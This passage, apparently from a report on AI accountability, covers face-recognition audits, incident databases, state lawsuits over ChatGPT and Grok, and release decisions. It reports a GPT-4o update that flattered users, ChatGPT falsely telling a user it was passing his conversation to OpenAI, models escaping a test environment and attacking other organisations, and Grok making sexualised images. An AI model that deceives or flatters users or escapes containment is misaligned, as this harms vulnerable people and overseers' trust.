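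Sexual images need more care, because reproducing one repeats the harm. Blurring the image doesn't help much if readers can find the original. In many countries it is a crime to keep sexual images of children, even for research, so researchers should report them to a hotline such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and publish only counts. Willis (2026) reports in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of Grok were still visible on X a week or more after their discovery. Some that X had marked as removed still opened at a separate web address. Links in a published report would have let readers view these images.

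### What changed after Gender Shades

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the Gender Shades photographs through the three named products again. They also tested two products that the first study had not covered: Amazon's Rekognition, which some American police forces used, and software from Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change |
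|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

The paper's summary gives the reductions as 17.7% to 30.4%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, IBM's error rate fell by about half and Microsoft's by more than 90%. All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

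The improvements at the three named companies are far too large to be chance. Microsoft and IBM referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is the best evidence that the study helped cause the change. IBM released its new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. But all three companies had the paper before the public did, so nobody can tell how much they would have done after a private warning alone.

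The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had run this test on their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. With only five companies, the three named ones would also have the three lowest error rates one time in ten even if naming had no effect and every ranking were equally likely. The gap between IBM, which the first study named, and Kairos, which it didn't, is only 5.5 points. The gap formula used earlier gives an interval of about −1 to 12 points, although it is rough here because both companies' software labelled the same faces.

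A stronger experiment would test ten products, publicly name five of them at random, and test all ten again before naming the rest. Customers of the other five would have to wait for a warning, so the design would suit only faults that do little damage in the meantime.

Fixing one harm can cause another. IBM responded to the problem partly by building a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people in the photographs had not agreed to their use in developing face recognition.

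### Amazon's reply

Before publication, researchers should send the company every factual claim about it and set a deadline for a reply. They should correct any errors and publish the reply, but change their conclusions only if the evidence changes. They should also test any new claims the company makes in its reply.

Amazon's response to *Actionable Auditing* contains most of the usual objections. Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud computing business, called the paper misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Buolamwini's answers are in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

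| Amazon's objection | Buolamwini's answer |
|---|---|
| The study tested gender labelling, which uses different technology from the face matching that police rely on | Every system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and police can use gender labels to narrow a search |
| Results mean little without a confidence threshold, and police should use 99% | Software can be confident and wrong, and users often keep the default settings |
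| The researchers tested an old version, and Amazon made major improvements in November 2018 | Some customers keep using old versions, and Amazon had not said how many had switched |
| Amazon's own test on 12,000 images found no significant difference between ethnic groups | Amazon gave too little information about its test data for anyone to assess the result |

Amazon was right about the task, but it was reasonable to worry about matching. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from across the industry. In one-to-one matching, the institute found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

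A confidence threshold can lower a reported error rate by excluding uncertain answers. IBM tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% Raji and Buolamwini had found, but it counted only answers above 99% confidence. In a hypothetical test, software that is unsure about 100 of 271 women and mislabels six of the other 171 would also have an error rate of 3.5% above the threshold, despite having no confident answer for more than a third of the women. A study that uses a threshold should therefore also report how many people in each group fall below it.

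A recommended threshold protects people only if customers use it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used one, Biometric Update reports. The office later said that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon's advice had also been inconsistent. When the ACLU published an earlier test of Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson recommended a threshold of at least 95% for police, while a company blog post on the same day recommended 99%, according to POGO, a US government watchdog. Publishing results at both the default and the recommended settings would be the fairest approach.

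Amazon's complaint about the version tested was the easiest to settle, because the researchers could have run the photographs through the new version. The test was five months old when Amazon replied.

Chance can't explain the last disagreement, because Amazon tested 1,000 women in each ethnic group and could hardly have missed a gap as large as the one Raji and Buolamwini found. Differences in the software version, the photographs or the threshold could explain it. The grouping could too, since "African American" covers a wide range of skin tones. Amazon published neither its photographs nor its error rates, so outsiders could not determine the cause.

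Buolamwini objected that studies of face analysis often leave out faces the software fails to detect, which can hide the worst failures. Raji and Buolamwini also left such faces out of their own error rates. They could have given a second rate that counted every undetected face as an error.

Buolamwini's main concern was that police could abuse even "completely flawless" face recognition products, as she wrote in a June 2018 letter to Amazon quoted by FedScoop. Two years later, during protests over racism in policing, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused sales to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law on the technology. The research gave campaigners numbers to use, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more to these decisions.

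### What companies report themselves

Companies seldom announce their own failures, but those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these filings covered the harms in incident databases. They took 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after the incident, and compared the kind of harm with the kinds of risk in the filings.

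Companies themselves reported only 33 incidents, or 1.7%. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that kind of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them. In the other 950 cases, 50% of the total, the company disclosed the risk neither before nor after the incident.

The filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a crash of driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A likely reason is that someone hurt in a crash can sue for money, but no particular person can sue over a decline in the quality of public debate.

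Disclosure has grown since ChatGPT appeared. The share of incidents with an undisclosed kind of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the number of these incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, so companies' disclosures may only have kept pace with a growing number of incidents overall.

This method is generous to companies because it can count a general sentence about inaccurate AI as disclosure of a specific failure. Even if any mention of AI harm had counted, 26% of the incidents would still have had no match. The study also leaves out companies that were not registered, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. An omission isn't necessarily unlawful, since the rules exist to protect investors.

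The filings don't show whether publicity makes products safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines that comes closer. A change in the law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that injuries fell at these owners' mines compared with mines whose owners were not registered. Showing investors information that was already public apparently helped. However, AI products don't yet have an equivalent of the standard injury counts used for mines.

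### Reported responses and repair for victims

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies, governments and others reportedly do after an incident. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from the three main incident databases, using one news article for each entry. They used language models to extract and sort the responses, and classified 6,893 of the entries.

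Popchanovska and colleagues started from an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risks, but it did not cover many of the responses, so they added four categories:

- corrections and restrictions, such as limiting a feature
- legal and regulatory action
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

These accounted for between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database.

A single article may miss a lawsuit or repair that comes long after the first report. The classification also does not distinguish promises from completed actions, so a company that announces an audit and then drops it is classified the same way as one that carries it out. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to measure whether responses worked. They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need. That is plausible when the denial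 is false, but some denials are correct, and Amazon's objection about face matching was partly right.

Xiao and colleagues looked more closely at what victims receive, using 1,060 entries from the AIAAIC Repository. Somebody acknowledged the harm in 54% of the entries and tried to establish who was responsible in 47%. Some wider reform followed in 28%, but only 15% included a remedy for the people harmed. Six percent included compensation, and in 4% the company withdrew the product or feature.

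Confidential settlements would make the compensation figure too low, and coding errors could make it too high. A language model did the coding, and its labels matched those of human coders for 87% of the actions checked. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for about 30 of the 64 cases.

The distinction between fixing a product and repairing a harm is useful whatever the exact figures are. A more accurate face recognition model would not make up for the six months Kimberlee Williams spent in jail. Researchers can ask a company what it will change in the product and, separately, what it will do for people it has already harmed, such as deleting images, reviewing rejected applications or paying compensation.

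Publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software but not to correct the problems the audits reveal. Employers can also decide that the law doesn't apply to them. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study, they found audit reports from only 18.

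None of these three collections can show what publicity achieves, because they contain only incidents that somebody publicised. Measuring its effect would require comparing these incidents with similar harms that stayed private, and nobody has a list of those. The collections contain cases where pressure probably mattered. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. In both cases the company faced a regulator or a court as well as bad publicity.

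### From a finding to a lawsuit

In her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to apply laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices to face analysis. States are now using such laws against the makers of chatbots and image generators.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's page on parental controls at the start. Eight states sued the company in October, and Oregon followed on 17 November, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children, and is asking for $2.035 billion.

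Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, so outside evidence is especially important. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" in which ChatGPT exposed children to harmful messages and wrote suicide notes. This description fits the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test.

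A claim of misrepresentation depends on whether the company described its product truthfully. A test with simulated users can provide direct evidence of that, although it can't measure harm to real children. If a company tells parents that it will alert them to a crisis and then doesn't, its statement may be misleading even if no child has been harmed. Proof of actual harm would probably matter more to the amount of any compensation.

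Oregon also alleges that the teen version of ChatGPT did not alert parents when a young user raised suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If Oregon's evidence comes from newly linked accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's did, OpenAI can cite the three-hour delay in its defense.

Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits over Grok on 23 November, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). The defendants include X and SpaceX, which now owns both X and Grok. The two attorneys general, both Democrats, argue that Elon Musk's businesses avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot, according to Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* that Oregon wants the company to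 give up its profits from the tool.

Virginia's case has the clearest link to an outside study. Willis reports that Attorney General Jay Jones cited the Center's estimates of 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 that appeared to show children. Virginia is suing over images made without consent, but the larger figure is worldwide and includes images made with consent.

How the court counts violations could matter even more. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). The maximum would be $2.5 million if the court counted each of 1,000 unlawful images as a violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Virginians whom the companies had misled about their safeguards.

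SpaceX's AI business says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the company told Newsweek that people who tried to make such images broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may describe some users, but it's a poor general explanation, because users had explicitly asked for the images in the roughly 1,500 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, all after X had restricted the feature.

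The FTC can demand records that outside researchers never see. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, using a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Such records might show how often a safeguard failed in real use, but the FTC normally keeps them confidential during an investigation.

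Researchers should expect lawyers and politicians to repeat their numbers without the surrounding explanation. Even a study's own author can misquote a figure, as in Buolamwini's written testimony to Congress, which gives the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men in Gender Shades as 0.08% instead of 0.8%. A report that may end up in a lawsuit should define each headline figure where it appears, in the same sentence if possible. Researchers should also keep the original logs, with dates and product versions, because the company's lawyers will probably ask for them.

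## Deciding whether to release a product with known harms

The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Grok concern products that their makers had judged ready for the public. No product with millions of users is harmless, so before launching one, a company has to decide how much harm to accept and how long to wait for a safer version.

### Who gains from an early launch

A company that launches early gets revenue, customers who may stay for years and data about how people use the product. Users get something they want sooner. The harm falls on a small share of those users and on people who never chose the product, such as the women whose photographs Grok edited. The company loses money from this harm only if the people harmed sue successfully, customers leave in protest or a regulator acts. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality.

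Competition makes delaying a release more expensive. Suppose a company delays a faulty product, and 70% of the people who would have used it use a rival's product with the same fault instead. The delay prevents only 30% of the harm, and the company may not win back the customers it lost. A manager who wants a safer product may still refuse to wait unless competitors have to wait too.

Targets for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, also add to the pressure to release. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, set staff a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to the New York Times. Young users also bring in revenue. Williams and Scurrell cite an estimate that the major social platforms earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans under 18.

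A safeguard that shortens conversations works against engagement targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that after the company's joint study with MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues had a point, since participants in the study chose how long to talk. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needs much less evidence than a claim that ChatGPT makes people ill.

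Launch dates can also lead companies to rush testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

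### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's new chatbot will have 10 million users a week. The average user gains 0.01 healthy days a week from it, or about 14 minutes. Each week one user in 10,000 has a crisis because of the chatbot and loses 30 healthy days. In total, users gain 100,000 healthy days a week from the chatbot and lose 30,000 to the 1,000 crises it causes.

Four more weeks of testing would reveal a fault that causes 80% of the crises. If the company launches now instead, it will find and fix the same fault after T weeks of public use. Waiting costs users 4 × 100,000 = 400,000 healthy days. It spares them the fixable crises for T weeks and the other 20% for four weeks:

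harm avoided = 30,000 × (0.8 × T + 0.2 × 4)

The table also covers an update to an existing chatbot. While users wait, they keep the old version, which does not have the fault. They lose only the improvement, so their loss here is a tenth as large.

| | Time to find the fault in use | Benefit lost by waiting | Harm avoided by waiting | Better for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 4 weeks | 400,000 days | 120,000 days | Launch now |
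| New product | 52 weeks | 400,000 days | 1,272,000 days | Wait |
| Update | 4 weeks | 40,000 days | 120,000 days | Wait |
| Update | 3 days | 40,000 days | 34,000 days | Launch now, narrowly |

The choice depends most on how long the fault would last after launch. Waiting is better if the company would take more than about 16 weeks to fix the fault in the new product, or more than about five days to fix it in the update. If the fault would last a year, waiting is better even if crises are only a third as common as the company thinks.

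This calculation assumes that the extra tests find the fault. If they miss it, the company will need just as long to find it after the later launch. Waiting then avoids only 24,000 lost days, whatever T is, so the delay is nearly a pure loss. The calculation also allows many small gains to offset one person's crisis. That is easier to defend when those who gain and the person harmed all chose the product than when the person harmed never used it.

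### Three positions

OpenAI favours releasing products in stages and learning from how people use them, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) argues that, for subtle problems, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that they grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

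Others want companies to show that a product is safe before they release it. In a 2023 statement published by DAIR, Timnit Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors placed the "onus of creating tools that are safe to use" on the companies that build and deploy them. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, asked the same year that companies "affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm". Its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* looked to the US drug regulator as a model. Williams and Scurrell also cite the examples of aircraft, which an independent authority has to certify, and company accounts, which outsiders have to audit.

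The third position is that delaying a release also does harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His firm invests in AI companies, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. For example, someone who cannot afford a therapist may go without help until a useful chatbot is released.

The history of medicines supports the last two positions. In the early 1960s the American regulator Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. The United States then tightened its drug law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the change had more than halved the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists have disputed that estimate.

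The three camps differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. OpenAI says it tests its most advanced models before launch for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and medicines regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. The camps mainly disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether a product is safe, and who should decide. OpenAI's approach lets the company launch and monitor for harm, while AI Now's would make it wait until it has convinced somebody else that the product is safe. Andreessen also counts the people who go without the product, which is fair if there is evidence that it helps them. A trial of a therapy chatbot, such as the one by Heinz and colleagues, is that kind of evidence, but only for the chatbot tested.

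A clinical trial is also a release in stages, but the participants have agreed to take part, the researchers measure health, and independent reviewers can stop the trial. A chatbot company could copy most of this, though a first stage would reveal harm only if the company measured it. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each week, a one-week first stage with 30,000 users has a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and would harm about three people instead of 1,000. By the rule of thumb used for the taxi study, showing that an update has doubled such a harm, from one to two in 10,000, would take roughly 240,000 users on each version, which is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

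### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people, but the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

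OpenAI fully released the model on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings it had used in training. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it thinks this helped make the model more agreeable. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to score well when users rate it, even if it has become too agreeable.

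OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the rate OpenAI published later that year, 0.15%, 750,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. Even in three or four days, several hundred thousand people in that state could have talked to a chatbot that was unusually ready to agree with them, though nobody knows how many it harmed.

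Public use revealed within days what the tests had missed, which is a fair point in favour of iterative deployment. But this was an update, so users would have lost very little by waiting, and the testers had already given OpenAI a reason to wait. The company has since promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. That moves it some way towards AI Now's position, although it still makes the decision itself. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because blocked launches leave no public record.

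### Finding rarer harms after launch

Almost every user could see that the updated GPT-4o was flattering them, but OpenAI's ability to learn from rarer and more private harms depends on how well it examines users' conversations. OpenAI combines automatic detection, user reports and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at the company has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up.

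Platformer's *OpenAI wants to moderate your content* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, millions of people a week send messages that suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people. Reading one conversation from each of them, at five minutes per conversation, would take roughly 2,500 full-time staff. Software therefore has to select the few conversations that a person will see, and no one may ever see a conversation that it ranks too low.

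Over several weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. This suggests that the company had the means to notice the problem, though it does not prove that anyone there saw a flag at the time. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. A user who believed this would have had no reason to contact the company directly.

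Detecting a danger also does little good unless the company has decided how to respond. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege in lawsuits described by Mother Jones (2026) that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning it and, after an internal debate, chose not to warn the authorities. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Reporting every alarming conversation to the police would also be a bad rule, because most people who write about violence never commit any. A company needs to set its threshold for reporting conversations before launch, when the people setting it aren't under pressure from a particular case.

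### Grok's image editing

xAI had clear warning about Grok. In August 2025 it released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at The Verge found that the tool produced topless video of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. In late December X nevertheless made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted.

The abuse was visible almost at once because Grok posted its replies in public. On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying subscribers, which Britain's government criticised as turning unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. X took 11 days from 29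 December to restrict the feature and 16 to address the undressing of real people, whereas OpenAI had taken about three days to begin withdrawing its update. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, so at that rate each extra day added roughly 270,000.

A company that learns only from its users will miss harm to other people. Usage figures would have made the launch look very successful, because the number of images rose fourteenfold. But the people in the photographs were often not the ones requesting the images, so their distress did not show up as customer dissatisfaction.

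The argument that delaying a release leads to deaths has almost no force here. xAI could have released the editor for landscapes, objects and invented characters while it tested edits of real people. Users would have lost very little, and anyone testing the editor before launch could have found the most serious harm by typing the obvious request.

### ChatGPT for Teens

The launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 is a harder case, because teenagers were already using chatbots. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media study in which half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. Delaying the teen version would have left OpenAI's younger users with its existing protections. Launching early was therefore reasonable if the new version was safer than what it replaced, even if it was far from safe.

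OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections by default. The company would automatically place users in the teen version if they gave an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimated they were under 18. The announcement also said OpenAI was adding alerts to parents about eating disorders. It didn't mention that these would start 23 days later, or that alerts might not work at first on newly linked accounts. A parent could easily have thought the whole system was running on the first day.

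ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas of Common Sense Media's tests, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI had also released its first report on teen use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). That report would have been more useful to parents before the launch.

OpenAI published new tests for under-18s in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The tests cover how the models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. But a model can pass all of them even if alerts to parents never arrive, because the alerts are a separate part of the product. Before launch, the company could have linked a few hundred test accounts to parent accounts, triggered an alert on each and published how many arrived and how quickly.

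### What checks before release miss

The same gap appears across the industry. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model and its limits. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the template's placeholder asking for details. About 2% of all the cards gave a substantive description of any risk. The team compared these descriptions with the MIT repository of risks identified by researchers and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

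| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%). These were also common in the incidents, at 27% and 24%, so developers were right to worry about them. But they mostly overlooked the harm people might do with a working model.

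The incident shares reflect what newspapers cover, and many models on Hugging Face are small experiments that have never been involved in an incident. The developers' percentages also count text that one developer copied from another. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 4% and 22%, but they do mean that the figures don't measure the true frequency of each harm.

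In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned one main cause to each of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They attributed 779 (59%) to failures in how organisations designed, governed or used a product, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to failures of the model and 59 (4%) to privacy failures.

Two cases show what a test of the model alone would miss. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The app worked as designed, and the girls had never used it, so no age check on users would have protected them. At a school in the Baltimore area, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Detectors will always make some mistakes, but this one became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted, a check the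 school could have required.

Testing before launch could have caught some of the incidents in the 59%. Jiao and colleagues put Snapchat's chatbot in that group because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which a tester posing as a 13-year-old could have found. The two coders also agreed only moderately on causes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers call these results provisional. Because 86% of the cases came from the OECD's monitor, which draws on news reports, the data probably underrepresent harms that seldom reach the news, such as slowly growing dependence. The study gives good reason to test the whole product, including its accounts, alerts and human procedures, but is less reliable as a guide to how many harms such tests would prevent.

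### Rules that change the incentive

Liability makes the company pay for some of the harm that others would otherwise bear. In the invented example, suppose the company earns $1 per user per week. A four-week delay costs it $40 million. If the fault would otherwise last a year, the delay prevents 42,400 crises. Waiting saves the company money only if it expects to pay more than about $940 per crisis on average. If one victim in 1,000 wins compensation, the average award would have to exceed about $940,000 for the delay to save money.

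Courts and legislators have begun to raise that expected cost. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI proceed because the app could count as a product, which makes it easier to sue over a dangerous design. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological injury and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Liability still works poorly when victims don't know that a system harmed them, when each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, or when a start-up has no money to pay damages.

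Before providers release a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, the EU's AI Act will require them to assess its risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers will check their own compliance. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when these duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Postponing the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 therefore gives companies more time to comply, but also more time to release systems that will be largely exempt.

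Other proposals would require outside testing. Williams and Scurrell want three layers of it: automated simulations, attacks by experts, and monitoring after release. They cite a finding that even in medicine, only 9% of AI tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for such monitoring. Jiao and colleagues would switch off risky features for children by default, including intimate role-play and realistic editing of photographs of real people. The White House's arrangement for outside auditors is voluntary, but a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The bill concentrates on catastrophic dangers, so a chatbot that flatters its users might pass.

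Critics of mandatory testing say it protects the large firms it is meant to restrain. A $2 million test is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 40% for one that earns $5 million. Privacy law offers some evidence for this. In a 2022 study, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection rules took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have relied on practices the law was meant to stop, but others were probably useful products whose makers could not afford to comply.

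Regulators could reduce this problem by linking the duties to the number of people exposed. A start-up might release a general chatbot to 30,000 informed volunteers after basic checks, and pay for full outside testing only when it wanted to reach a million people. Governments could fund shared tests that small firms use for free. But the number of users is a poor measure of risk for products whose ordinary use injures someone else. An app that makes fake nude images from photographs of real people can harm every girl in a school even if only a handful of people use it, so its maker should have to prevent that harm before release.
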